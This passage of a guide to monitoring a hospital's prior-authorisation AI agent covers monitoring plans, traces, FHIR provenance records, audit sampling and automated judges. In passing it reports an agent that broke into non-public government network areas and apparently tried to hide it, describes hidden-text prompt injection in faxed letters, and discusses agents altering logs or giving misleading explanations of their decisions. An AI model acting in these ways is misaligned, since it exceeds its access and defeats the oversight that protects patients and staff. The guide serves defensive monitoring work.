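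The framework needs some adjustment for agents. Stanford can learn a good deal from whether clinicians act on a suggestion, because acting is a human decision. An agent that submits its own requests would always score 100% on that measure, so its impact has to be judged by a later result, such as how soon the patient gets the scan.

### Choosing a short list

There are soon more possible measures than people to review them. The University of California, San Francisco narrowed its list of measures by consensus, as its *IMPACC Monitoring* explains. It tried the process on its AI scribes, which draft notes from conversations between doctors and patients.

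Staff began with measures from published studies and sorted them by topic, such as safety and equity. A panel of AI officers, data scientists, clinicians and researchers then rated each measure from 1 to 9 for importance and for feasibility, and could add its own ideas. This was a modified Delphi process, which uses structured ratings to reach agreement among experts. Measures that scored at least 7 for importance and at least 5 for feasibility went forward. Smaller groups worked out which cases to sample, where to get the data and how to analyse it, and the full panel met again to choose the final measures.

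The different cut-offs make sense, because a measure that is easy to collect but unimportant wastes time. However, the feasibility cut-off can exclude important measures. A panel that gave "approved requests that named the wrong procedure" a 9 for importance and a 4 for feasibility would drop it, and those errors would go unnoticed. A hospital that copies the method should keep a list of important measures it rejected as impractical and review them each year, since better software may make some of them easy to collect.

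### A monitoring plan for the prior authorisation agent

The plan below is for the running example. On a typical day the agent starts 450 requests, submits 400, escalates 40 to staff and leaves 10 unfinished. It works seven days a week, and staff audit 140 of its 2,800 weekly submissions. These figures are invented. A real hospital would take its baselines for denials and waiting times from the months before the agent started, and would name a person for each role.

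| Measure | Baseline | Review | Owner | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed submissions | 400 sent, 10 unfinished a day | Daily | Authorisation manager | More than 25 unfinished | Clerks finish them; IT tests the links to insurers |
| Wrong patient | None sent | Every request, before sending | Patient safety officer | One sent | Pause the agent, withdraw the request, search for others |
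| Wrong code or missing evidence | 2% of audited requests | Weekly | Coding lead | 7 or more in 140 audits | Clerks approve that type of request until IT fixes the cause |
| Actions outside scope | None completed | Daily | IT security lead | One completed | Revoke the access token; examine the run |
| Escalations | 40 a day | Weekly | Authorisation manager | Below 20 or above 80 a day | Low: audit difficult cases. High: add clerks, look for a changed form |
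| Staff corrections | 56 a week | Weekly | Authorisation manager | Below 30 or above 85 | Low: enlarge the audit. High: sort corrections by cause |
| Denials | 8% of decisions | Weekly, by insurer | Billing director | 12% at any insurer | Clerks read 30 denials; hold new requests if the agent is at fault |
| Time to care | Median of 12 days from order | Monthly | Chief medical officer | 14 days | Find the step that causes the delay; decide whether to keep the agent |
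| Differences between patient groups | Denials of 7–9% in every group | Quarterly | Health equity lead | Any group above 12% | Audit 100 of that group's requests; correct the cause |

Wrong-patient errors, such as attaching another patient's letter to a request, need their own check because the daily audit samples only one request in twenty and would miss most of them. Software can compare the name, date of birth and record number on every attachment with those on the request. Errors the software catches in time are still worth reporting, because a run of near misses may show that the agent is mixing up charts. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) points to 2025 guidance that counts near misses with AI as patient safety events.

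The count of out-of-scope actions should come from EHR and network logs, not from the agent's own account of its work. Bettelheim reports a Cloud Security Alliance finding that an OpenAI agent researching Australian health spending broke into non-public parts of a government network and appeared to try to hide what it had done.

Escalations and corrections have lower limits as well as upper ones. If escalations drop from 40 a day to 15, the agent may have improved, or it may have started guessing in cases that it used to hand over. The lower limit for corrections follows from the error rate: if the agent gets eight requests wrong a day, staff should eventually correct 56 a week. If the audit still finds 2% wrong but staff are correcting only 20 a week, they are missing nearly two-thirds of the errors.

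Denials show errors that the audit missed, but they arrive late and can have other causes. An insurer may have tightened its criteria, so clerks read the denials before anyone holds back requests. Time to care takes even longer to measure and also depends on how many scanners the hospital has. The plan includes it because patients care about it more than anything else in the table, and because an agent that files perfect requests without getting anyone treated sooner may not be worth its cost.

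The audit is too small to compare patient groups. Staff audit 1,820 requests in a quarter, and about 91 of those would be for a group that makes up 5% of patients. The expected number of errors among those 91 is two, which is too few to show a difference. Insurers' decisions are available for nearly all of the group's requests, which also total 1,820, so the plan compares denials and uses the audit to find out why they differ.

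The limit also has to suit the error rate. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI for Medical AI Ethics Policy* gives the example of an alert that triggers when accuracy differs between groups by more than 10%. An agent that was right for 98% of English speakers and 89% of Spanish speakers would not trigger it, although the error rate for Spanish speakers would be more than five times as high.

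### Checking the plan for gaps

People who write a plan tend to include the failures they have already seen, so a list drawn up by others can help them notice what they left out. NIST published one in March 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The team first drafted categories from 23 papers, with some help from three language models. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, for 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. Participants in the largest workshop proposed their own categories before seeing NIST's. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme, and the reading list grew to 87 papers.

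The result was six categories of monitoring. Compared with them, the hospital's plan looks like this:

- **Functionality**, or whether the system still works as intended. The wrong-patient and wrong-code measures cover this.
- **Operations**, or whether the service is consistent. Completed submissions cover it.
- **Human factors**, or how people and the system work together. Escalations and corrections cover part of this, but nothing in the plan shows whether the auditors read carefully.
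- **Security** against attack and misuse. The plan would catch an agent that used a forbidden tool. It would miss a faxed letter with hidden text that persuaded the agent to overstate a patient's symptoms, because submitting the request is within its scope.
- **Compliance** with laws and rules. The plan has nothing on this.
- **Large-scale impacts**, which NIST describes in terms of human flourishing. Time to care and patient groups are about as close as one hospital can get.

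The hospital could fill the security gap by planting such a letter in a test copy of the system each month and seeing what the agent does. For compliance, it could have an officer review the agent's records and disclosures every quarter.

The six categories come from what participants and published papers discussed. Rao and colleagues did not test whether a plan covering all six catches more errors. Compliance and operations drew fewer comments than the others. This may reflect who attended more than what matters in a hospital. The categories work well as a checklist, but an organisation with little time should prioritise a good audit over having a measure in every category.

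### How a monitoring plan fails

Uptime and volume don't show whether an agent's work is correct, but a plan that measures only these is the easiest to write because the software already produces both. An agent that misread an insurer's new form would still run all day and send its 400 requests, so the dashboard would look normal even though every request to that insurer was wrong. Volume can even rise when quality falls, because an agent that stops searching for missing evidence finishes sooner.

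A plan can also have good measures but nobody responsible for acting on them. One participant in NIST's workshops said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". In the running example, denials at one insurer might rise to 14% and set off an email to a shared mailbox. The billing team assumes IT is looking into it, IT sees no fault in the software, and nobody tells the vendor. Each row of the plan therefore needs one owner with the authority to carry out the response. A billing director who needs the vendor's permission to hold requests, for example, lacks that authority.

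Hospitals have a history of this kind of neglect. In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, staff at most institutions described ad hoc monitoring. The chief medical informatics officer of a large academic centre recalled that the centre had monitored nothing about five years earlier, and then began checking once a year. Annual checks may have been tolerable for a risk score that doctors could ignore, but the prior authorisation agent would send 2,920 wrong requests between checks even if its error rate never rose.

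The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) sets a modest minimum that would prevent much of this: a fixed schedule, named measures, and thresholds that trigger a formal decision on whether to keep the tool. It acknowledges that most organisations still depend on manual audits, so a hospital that lacks an automated dashboard can start monitoring without one.

The measures also need to be in place before the agent starts. Stanford has no performance figure for an automation that screens patients for transfer to a less intensive unit, because it introduced the tool before it was consistently collecting clinicians' feedback. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), from the same handbook as *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, warns that an institution that switches off an unmonitored tool after a visible failure rarely knows how long the tool had been performing badly. If the tool were an agent that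 submits requests, staff would not know how many months of requests to reopen.

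## Recording actions so that they can be reconstructed

If a hospital discovers in June that its agent has been misreading an insurer's form since March, staff have to work out which requests to reopen. They can do this only if the hospital kept a record of how the agent produced each one.

### What an access log leaves out

Hospitals already keep access logs of who opened or changed which record, and when. Roberts and Kowalczyk note that essentially every certified health IT product has audit logging. These logs work well for people because a privacy officer can ask the person about an entry, such as why a nurse opened a neighbour's chart.

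The log might show that the prior authorisation agent's account opened a patient's notes and letters at 10:02 and changed the authorisation status at 10:03. If the insurer denies the request four days later, the billing team can't tell from those entries which of the insurer's rules the agent applied or what information it took from the letters. The agent's own explanation would be weak evidence, as another agent's was after the PocketOS deletion.

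Error logs are also insufficient. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to run and maintain agents, argues that searching logs for abnormal patterns is inadequate for failures such as a faulty plan.

A trace is the ordered record of everything an agent read, decided and did in one run. A reader should be able to follow the steps, see which rule the agent applied, and compare what it proposed with what changed. The trace should also name whoever approved the action. TechTarget's *Key enterprise strategies for AI agent observability* adds the person or system that started the task, the models and tools involved, and the authority under which the agent acted.

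Samuel Gallagher of Egen, a technology services company, told TechTarget that a trace becomes useful when it contains enough information to reproduce the workflow. Repeating the workflow exactly may be impossible, because a model can respond differently to the same input and vendors withdraw old models. A more realistic aim for a hospital is to reconstruct what happened from its records.

### Logs, metrics, traces and spans

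A log is a list of dated entries, each about one event, such as "letter 7731 opened". A metric is a number tracked over time, such as requests submitted per hour. A span is the record of a single operation, with a start time, an end time and details such as which tool the agent used. The spans from one run share an identifier, and together they form its trace. *Observability in 2026* explains that programs pass this identifier in the header of each message so that the next program can add its own spans to the same trace.

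Suppose a metric shows that submissions have fallen from 50 an hour to 20. It doesn't show why, but staff can open a few traces from that hour, see that the agent is spending 30 seconds on each call to one insurer's website, and then look in the network log for the error.

Traces from different products are hard to combine if each product uses its own names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes shared names called semantic conventions. These let people who write monitoring code separately, in different programming languages, produce data that works with the same searches and dashboards (OpenTelemetry, 2026).

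OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes standard names for an agent's identifier and version, its conversation, the amount of text it processed and any error. Separate fields record the model the program requested and the model that responded, which can help a hospital notice that a vendor has substituted a newer model. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists later additions, including details of tool calls and a standard name for running a whole workflow.

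The standard data leaves out the full text of prompts, tool calls and results unless someone opts in to record it, according to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*. This default is sensible for patient data, but it may leave a hospital with a record that the agent opened a letter and no record of what the agent read in it.

The standard fields for running an agent also don't cover the insurer's rule, the person who approved the action, or a chart entry's value before and after a change. The hospital or its vendor has to add these.

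The conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. An earlier version renamed the AI provider field from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name", but OpenTelemetry told existing tools to keep using their old version by default. A search under the new name would miss traces from an older tool without producing an error. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, warns of silent failures. A hospital should look at some raw spans from each vendor before relying on a dashboard.

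### Connecting the trace to the chart

A software trace usually sits outside the EHR. FHIR has two types of record that can connect it to the chart: AuditEvent and Provenance.

An AuditEvent records that something happened. *Resource AuditEvent*, from FHIR's publisher HL7, defines its content as who, what, where, when and why, and the "who" can be software. In the current release, the entry can point to the doctor's order behind the event. It should also point to the specific version of any record involved, which helps when staff suspect that an agent used out-of-date information. A hospital could put the trace's identifier in the space for extra details. *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)* shows how to include the access token's identifier, so that staff can tell which credential the agent used.

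A provenance record describes how an item in the chart reached its current state. HL7's draft guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* shows how to use these records for AI. The record can identify the AI system and its version, the prompt, the data supplied, any human reviewer, and the item that the AI created or changed. It can also apply to a single field, such as one diagnosis in a report.

The guide makes Provenance optional and requires only a label on each item that AI influenced. The label doesn't show how much the AI contributed or whether a clinician checked the item. A hospital that wants to reconstruct its agents' actions should therefore require Provenance for everything the agents write to the chart.

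A system that keeps Provenance records also needs AuditEvents. If an agent tries to change a medication list and the EHR refuses, nothing in the chart changes, so Provenance has nothing to describe. An AuditEvent can record the failed attempt because it has an outcome field, for which HL7 lists no equivalent in Provenance. AuditEvents are meant for security, privacy and records staff, so a doctor who wonders where a diagnosis came from would need the Provenance record.

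Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) describes a system already working in Germany, which Malte Sussdorff built for two practices with about ten doctors. The software turns speech into text, disguises the patient's identity and uses a language model to suggest chart entries. After a doctor approves the entries, the software saves them with a Provenance record attached. The format is evidently practical for daily use, although an agent that sends hundreds of requests without approval would put more strain on it.

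### One request from order to denial

The trace below is for an MRI request in the running example, and its details are invented. Every entry also includes the run number (5127), the agent's account (PA-01) and a reference to the patient.

| Entry | Time | Action | Version or rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 Nov, 10:02:11 | Start from order 88214, MRI of the right knee | Agent 3.2, model 2026-09-15, prompt 14 | Run opened |
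| 2 | 10:02:14 | Read diagnoses and six months of notes | Chart as of 10:02:14 | No physiotherapy found |
| 3 | 10:02:20 | Get the insurer's criteria | Knee MRI criteria, version 7 | First attempt timed out; second used a saved copy. Physiotherapy required within 12 months |
| 4 | 10:02:52 | Search scanned letters | Letter 7731, version 1 | Physiotherapy ended 20 March 2026 |
| 5 | 10:03:05 | Fill in the form | Prompt 14 | "Physiotherapy" changed from blank to "completed 20 March 2026" |
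| 6 | 10:03:09 | Check before sending | Tier 3 policy, version 2 | Patient details match; no human approval required |
| 7 | 10:03:12 | Submit the request | Insurer's reference A-60392 | EHR status changed from "not requested" to "submitted" |
| 8 | 13 Nov, 09:40 | Receive the reply to A-60392 | Knee MRI criteria, version 8 | Denied: physiotherapy required within six months. EHR status changed from "submitted" to "denied" |

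The reply came four days after the agent had finished. The hospital could add the reply to the right run because it contained the same insurer reference number as entry 7. Entry 6 records that nobody had to approve the request. If the approval field were empty, a reader couldn't tell whether the policy allowed the request without approval or a step had failed.

Entry 3 of the trace shows the cause of the denial. The agent couldn't reach the insurer's website, so it used a saved copy of the criteria that predated version 8, which the insurer had introduced on 1 November. The trace also shows that the letter belongs to the right patient and that the date on the form matches the date in the letter. A clerk who saw only the denial and the letter might conclude that the agent had misread the date, and IT might then spend a week changing the prompt.

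The request was correct under the old criteria, so a better model would probably have made the same mistake. IT needs to give saved copies of the criteria an expiry date and have the agent escalate a case when it can't get the current ones.

IT can then search for all runs that used version 7 after 1 November. Suppose there are 36. In 27 of them, the physiotherapy had ended within six months, so those requests also meet the new criteria. One of the other nine has already been denied, which leaves eight for clerks to correct, some of them before the insurer replies. The daily audit could easily have missed all nine, because an auditor using the same saved copy would have found nothing wrong.

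### Whose account the agent uses

Letting an agent use a clerk's login is quick because the clerk already has suitable permissions, and an insurer may issue portal accounts only to named people. But the log would list the agent's actions as the clerk's, and if the agent went wrong, IT couldn't block it without locking out the clerk.

A separate account solves both problems. It takes more work to set up and gives the hospital another credential to protect. It can also make responsibility less clear if no person appears in the record. An AuditEvent can list several participants and mark which initiated the event, so the hospital can record both the agent and the person it acted for. A separate account is the better choice wherever the software allows it. For a portal that accepts only a person's login, the hospital could ask for a login that only the agent uses.

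An agent's identity is easily lost when it hands work to another agent. TechTarget advises organisations to preserve identity and authorisation at every handoff. Otherwise, if a scheduling agent asked the prior authorisation agent to send a request, the log would show only the second agent. Wang and colleagues warn that a compromised agent can cause others to take unauthorised actions when permissions pass between agents improperly.

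### What to keep and who should hold it

A trace can contain the full text that an agent read, or only references to it. The full text is the best evidence of what reached the model, particularly if a tool returned only part of a letter. But storing it creates a second copy of sensitive patient data, often in a system used by more engineers than clinicians.

References avoid most of this copying, but they work only if the EHR keeps old versions, because a link to today's medication list doesn't show what the agent saw in March. A hospital can store a hash (a short code calculated from the text) beside each reference so an investigator can later check whether the text has changed. It makes sense to use references for chart data and keep the full text of what the chart doesn't contain, such as the prompt template and the insurer's criteria.

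Sensitive data can get into traces even when nobody chooses to put it there. *Where Sensitive Data Hides in OpenTelemetry Pipelines, and How to Find It* (Kröhling, 2026) describes a bank that started a Java program with a password in the command. The monitoring software copied the whole command into the details attached to every span, so the bank's monitoring vendor received the password. Kröhling's company found the password by running a detector for personal data on the bank's telemetry. A hospital should run a similar search on its traces, since a file name or web address could expose a patient's name in the same way.

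Keeping only a sample of traces reduces cost and exposure, which can be reasonable for an advisory tool that answers thousands of questions a day. For an agent that acts, sampling discards the records that staff are most likely to need. With a 5% sample, the hospital would have traces for about three of the 56 wrong requests its agent sends each week. Software often selects which traces to keep at the start of each run, days before anyone knows that the insurer will deny the request.

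Sampling would also save little storage. The agent in the running example starts 450 runs a day with eight entries each, which makes 3,600 entries a day, or about 1.3 million a year. If an entry with references takes up two kilobytes, a year's traces need less than three gigabytes. The hospital should keep all of them for at least as long as the law requires, and use sampling only for full text and for systems that only read.

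Vendors often hold the logs because the agent runs on their servers. A vendor can see internal steps that the hospital can't, and its engineers know how to interpret them. But the hospital might lose access to the logs when the contract ends, and in a dispute over who caused an error, it would depend on evidence held by the vendor. If the hospital holds the logs, it can link them to patients' charts and compare agents from different vendors, but it needs staff who can run the logging system.

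*Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began a public beta that lets customers send traces from its platform to their own monitoring tools. Hospitals should ask for a copy of their traces in the contract, with the fields listed by name, because "access to logs" could mean a monthly summary.

### How records mislead

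Traces often break between systems. If a program fails to pass on the shared identifier, its spans are still recorded but are no longer linked to the run. OpsPilot's *Observability Gap Detection with OpenTelemetry* calls this one of the most common hidden gaps and says a small configuration change typically fixes it. The hospital can make that change in systems it controls, but an insurer is unlikely to return the hospital's run number, so staff have to match replies by the insurer's own reference. If a request goes by fax, there may be no such reference, and the agent should print the run number on the cover sheet.

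Records can also go missing. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) points out that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. A transfer between services can silently drop data even when every service is running and the error rate is low. The hospital can catch this by comparing the totals in its traces and the insurers' portals every day. If the portals list 400 new requests and the traces contain 370, the hospital needs to account for the other 30.

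Retries can hide errors, as they nearly did in the MRI request. If the log had kept only the final result of entry 3, it would have shown a success without the time-out. Each attempt therefore needs its own span. This matters even more for submissions, because an insurer may receive a request but fail to confirm it. If the agent then tries again, the insurer has two copies, and a trace with both attempts explains the duplicate.

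An agent that can edit its own log can remove evidence, either through a fault or because an attacker controls it. HL7 notes that systems that store AuditEvents would not generally allow anyone to update or delete them. A hospital can apply the same rule to traces by sending each entry immediately to a separate store, where the agent's account can add entries but not change them. The agent could still write a false entry. HL7 also expects every system involved in an event to record it separately, and treats missing or conflicting entries as a sign of a security problem. If the agent's trace shows that it opened one chart and the EHR's log shows six, someone should investigate.

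A model's explanations of its own decisions need similar caution. In entry 5, the agent might have added "patient meets the insurer's current criteria". An investigator who relied on that sentence would have missed the outdated copy. Even a sensible explanation may leave out what affected the decision. For example, an agent might write that it escalated a case because the evidence was weak, when it would have submitted the same evidence if the letter had been typed instead of handwritten.

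An agent's stated reasons are still worth keeping because they suggest what to test. The investigator can rerun the case in a test copy of the system with one thing changed, such as typing out the handwritten letter, and see whether the agent still escalates it. Each version needs several runs because a model's behaviour can vary between runs. If the agent escalates the handwritten letter in nine runs out of ten and the typed one in only one, the handwriting very likely mattered, even if the agent's stated reasons didn't mention it.

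### A test with ten actions

A hospital can check its records by asking someone outside the team that runs the agent, such as an internal auditor, to reconstruct ten randomly chosen actions. Using only the stored records, the auditor writes down:

- what started the run, and under whose authority
- what the agent read, and in which version
- which rule, model and prompt it used
- what it proposed, and who approved it, if anyone
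- what changed, and how the insurer replied

The team then compares each account with the chart and the insurer's portal. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the action was correct, which requires different evidence and often a clinician.

The auditor should pick the ten actions from the insurers' lists of requests received or from the EHR's log of changes, because picking from the traces would exclude any action that left none. Setting a time limit also helps, because at a day each, reconstructing the 36 requests that used the old criteria would take one person more than seven working weeks.

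Ten successes rule out only large gaps. If the records were inadequate for a quarter of all actions, the hospital would pass about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). If they were inadequate for a tenth, it would pass about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Repeating the test every month gives much better evidence, because a hospital with inadequate records for 2.5% of actions would have about a 5% chance of passing all 120 checks in a year.

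A single failure can be useful straight away. If the auditor can't find out which version of the criteria the agent used, the team can add a field for it before the next insurer changes its rules.

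## Checking whether the actions were right

A complete trace shows how an agent produced a request, but the request may still be wrong. In the MRI example, the agent completed every step but applied outdated criteria. To learn how often this happens, the hospital has to compare the agent's requests with something other than the agent's own account.

### Four ways to find an error

The hospital can check whether actions were right using fixed rules, expert audits, an automated judge (a language model that scores or flags another system's work) and later events. The delays and costs below are for the running example.

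| Source | Delay | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, such as "physiotherapy ended within six months" | Seconds, before sending | Staff time to write rules and keep them current | Anything nobody wrote a rule for |
| Expert audit of a random sample | A day or more | About 10 minutes of skilled time per request | Most individual errors, because auditors read only 5% of requests |
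| Automated judge | Seconds to minutes | Cents per request, plus the audits needed to validate it | Errors that the judge's model doesn't recognise |
| Denials, staff corrections and other later events | Days to months | Little, because staff record them anyway | Wrong requests that the insurer approves |

If a rule can express an error, writing the rule is usually best, because software can then check all 400 requests before they are sent. But an outdated rule can miss errors. A check that still allowed twelve months since physiotherapy would have passed the MRI request.

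In radiology, later events are often the best evidence of whether an AI system was right, because they come from outside the hospital's software. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to compare AI findings with pathology results or the patient's final outcome where possible, and otherwise with the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging. An insurer's decision also comes from outside the software, but it is weaker evidence than a biopsy because an insurer can deny a correct request.

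Each source misses errors that another can find, so combining them makes sense. Duke Health researchers did this in 2025, using human review, automated scores and simulated edge cases to check software that writes notes and drafts replies to patients, according to Axios' *Duke researchers examine AI safety in a health care setting*. The notes were generally fluent and clear, but performance fell significantly when a visit involved new drugs, which an average over ordinary visits could easily have hidden.

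### How many requests to audit

An audit can estimate the error rate only if software picks the requests at random. Auditors who choose for themselves tend to pick requests that look odd or quick to read.

Suppose auditors read 300 random requests and find no errors. If the agent handled 1% of all requests wrongly, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after n audits without an error is about 3/n. At 20 audits a day, 300 audits take 15 days. After one week, or 140 audits, without an error, the limit is about 2.1%, which is too high to show that the agent has improved on its 2% baseline.

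It takes longer to show that the agent has got worse. Say the hospital wants to notice if the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. It has to accept some risk of a false alarm, here 5%, and some risk of missing a real change, here 20% (statisticians would call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power). The number of audits is then

n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 390.

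1.645 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The hospital would investigate if it found 13 or more errors in 390 audits, where it would normally expect about eight. At 20 audits a day, reaching 390 takes about 20 days. In that time, an agent with a 4% error rate would send 320 wrong requests instead of the usual 160.

Smaller changes take many more audits to detect because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates. Telling 3% from 2% takes about 1,400 audits, or 70 days. The monitoring plan's weekly trigger of seven errors in 140 audits would catch a rise to 10% in almost any week, but a doubling to 4% in only about a third of weeks. Testing every week also makes false alarms more likely, so methods for detecting drift have to allow for repeated testing.

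All of these calculations depend on the auditor being right. If auditors miss a quarter of the errors, a 2% error rate will look like 1.5%, and an auditor who passes requests without reading them will find no errors at all. The hospital can measure how reliable its auditors are by giving some requests to two auditors who don't see each other's answers. It also helps to hide the agent's explanation until the auditor has reached a verdict, because a plausible explanation can persuade a tired auditor.

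### Rare errors with grave consequences

A simple random sample is a poor way to find rare errors. If one request in a thousand contained a mistake that could seriously harm a patient, the agent would send about three such requests a week, and auditors reading 140 requests a week would find one about every seven weeks.

The hospital can improve its chances by auditing a larger share of the actions where a mistake would do most harm, which the action tiers already identify. Suppose the hospital has started letting the agent prepare urgent requests, which are in tier 4 and make up 20 of the 400 requests a day. A clerk approves each urgent request before it goes out, so the audit looks for errors the clerk missed. A simple random sample of 20 requests a day would include about one urgent request, so auditing 300 urgent requests would take about 300 days. If auditors instead read ten urgent and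 ten routine requests a day, they would audit 300 urgent requests in a month.

The sample no longer resembles the agent's work, so the hospital has to reweight the result. Each audited request should count for the number of requests it represents. After four weeks, the figures might be:

| | Routine (tier 3) | Urgent (tier 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 10,640 | 560 |
| Requests audited | 280 | 280 |
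| Errors found | 5 | 14 |
| Requests that each audit represents | 38 | 2 |
| Estimated wrong requests | 190 | 28 |

The raw count is 19 errors in 560 audits, or 3.4%. This overstates the overall rate because half the audits were of urgent requests, which had a 5% error rate. The reweighted estimate is 218 wrong requests out of 11,200, or 1.9%. The hospital should also report each tier separately, because the overall rate doesn't show that errors are more common among the patients a delay would harm most.

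Oversampling leaves fewer audits for routine requests. With 280 instead of 532, the margin of error for those requests is nearly 40% wider. Staff also have to exclude from this calculation any errors they found in other ways, such as through a patient's complaint. They should still correct those errors, but the requests weren't chosen at random, so including them would distort the estimate.

### What an automated judge's flags mean

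An automated judge can read every request, which no hospital could afford to have its auditors do. But most requests are correct, so even a good judge raises more false alarms than true ones.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of wrong requests and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. Of 400 submissions a day, eight are wrong and 392 are correct.

- Wrong requests flagged: 8 × 0.90 ≈ 7
- Correct requests flagged: 392 × 0.05 ≈ 20
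- Total flagged: about 27

Only about 27% of the flagged requests are wrong, so clerks may start to dismiss the flags, and the order in which staff read them becomes important. The judge is still very useful, because auditors who read 20 random requests a day find an error about every two or three days, whereas those who read the day's 27 flagged requests find about seven.

A larger share of the same judge's flags would be correct if the agent made more mistakes. If the agent got 10% of requests wrong, the judge would flag 54 requests, and 36 of those flags would be correct. A vendor that reports the share of its judge's flags that are correct should therefore also report the agent's error rate in the data it used.

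The share of requests the judge flags is a poor measure of the agent's error rate. If the judge flags 90% of wrong requests and 5% of correct ones, it flags 6.7% of all requests when only 2% are wrong. A hospital that knows both rates can correct for this: (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 2%. But if the judge actually flags 6% of correct requests, the same 6.7% implies an error rate of only about 0.8%, less than half the first estimate. It is safer to keep a random audit to measure the error rate and use the judge to find errors to correct.

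The random audit also covers requests that the judge passed. About 373 requests a day go unflagged, and together they contain slightly less than one error on average. Staff would miss these errors if they read only the flagged requests.

### How well judges agree with clinicians

The simplest check on a judge, counting how often it agrees with an expert, can be badly misleading when errors are rare. In the running example, a judge that never flagged anything would agree with perfect auditors 98% of the time, while the judge that catches 90% of errors would agree only 95% of the time because of its false alarms. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, ranks them correctly, with zero for the judge that flags nothing and about 0.4 for the useful one.

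*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of such judges published between January 2023 and February 2026. Simple agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% in the 13 studies the review compared on that measure, with a median of 83%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in the ten studies compared on it. One judge agreed with clinicians 80% of the time but had a kappa of 0.59, because one rating was much more common than the others. Another judge's agreement fell from 83% to 51% when it had to match the majority of experts instead of any one of them.

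AI judges do best on narrow questions. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Croxford and colleagues that found high agreement on clinical summaries, a relatively constrained task. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), judges had tasks such as extracting a diagnosis or finding its position in a list. Measured against a clinician, each judge was right in at least 95% of its positive answers and found at least 96% of what it should have.

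Broader questions give much less consistent results. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with physicians on five clinical reasoning tasks. On three tasks, the best commercial model agreed with physicians at least as often as physicians agreed with each other. It fell short on the other two, agreeing 84% of the time on patient management decisions, compared with 95% among physicians, and 87% of the time on difficult published cases, compared with 92%. No single untuned model matched physicians on all five. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians 68% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 agreed only 28–30% of the time using the same scoring guide. Newer models may do better, but a hospital couldn't have predicted from the other tasks which models would do poorly on these cases.

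AI judges can also get rankings wrong. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), models and specialists compared the same AI tools. The models generally agreed with the specialists about the best tool but not about the rest. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement with the specialists averaged 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, partly because GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers. Buckley and colleagues tested three other models on four tasks and found no systematic self-preference. The evidence is mixed, but choosing a judge from a different company than the agent's model is a simple precaution. Li and colleagues warn that related models can share blind spots, in which case the judge would miss the errors that the agent tends to make.

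Combining several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Some of the highest agreement in Li and colleagues' review came from groups of models. But in the specialists' study, a group of models scored −0.07, worse than two of the individual judges.

The evidence on whether judges are generally too lenient is mixed. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians about whether answers handled uncertainty properly, though the comparison covered only 50 items. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents that deal with patients, the judges tended to be stricter than clinicians. Their scores were within one point of the clinicians' 93% of the time for conversational quality and 79% for clinical safety, the lowest of six criteria. They were slightly more lenient than clinicians only on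 task completion, which could lead a hospital to overlook work its agent left unfinished.

*AI Consilium* sensibly concludes from this kind of evidence that a judge should be validated against physicians separately for each criterion. For the prior authorisation agent, it would also help to replace "is this request correct?" with narrower questions, such as whether the date on the form matches the date in the letter. The hospital could then use the judge for the questions where it agrees with auditors and leave the others to people.

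A hospital can also train a judge on its own experts' decisions. Buckley and colleagues did this with a smaller open model, using between 2 and 46 physician-scored cases for each task. Its agreement with physicians rose on all five tasks, including a rise from 82% to 92% on the difficult published cases. Adding examples to the prompt did not consistently help. The trained model can run on a single graphics card inside the hospital, so patient data doesn't have to be sent elsewhere. But it learns the preferences of the physicians who scored its examples, so it will score leniently if they did.

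Measuring what share of errors a judge catches is slow because wrong requests are rare. At an error rate of 2%, the random audit needs about 1,500 requests, or 75 days, to find 30 wrong ones. If the judge caught 27 of those 30, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%. The hospital can get an earlier indication by planting errors in correct requests in a test copy of the system, such as a changed date, and checking whether the judge catches them. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so this test is more reliable for exposing a bad judge than for confirming a good one.

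### The Hyperscribe study

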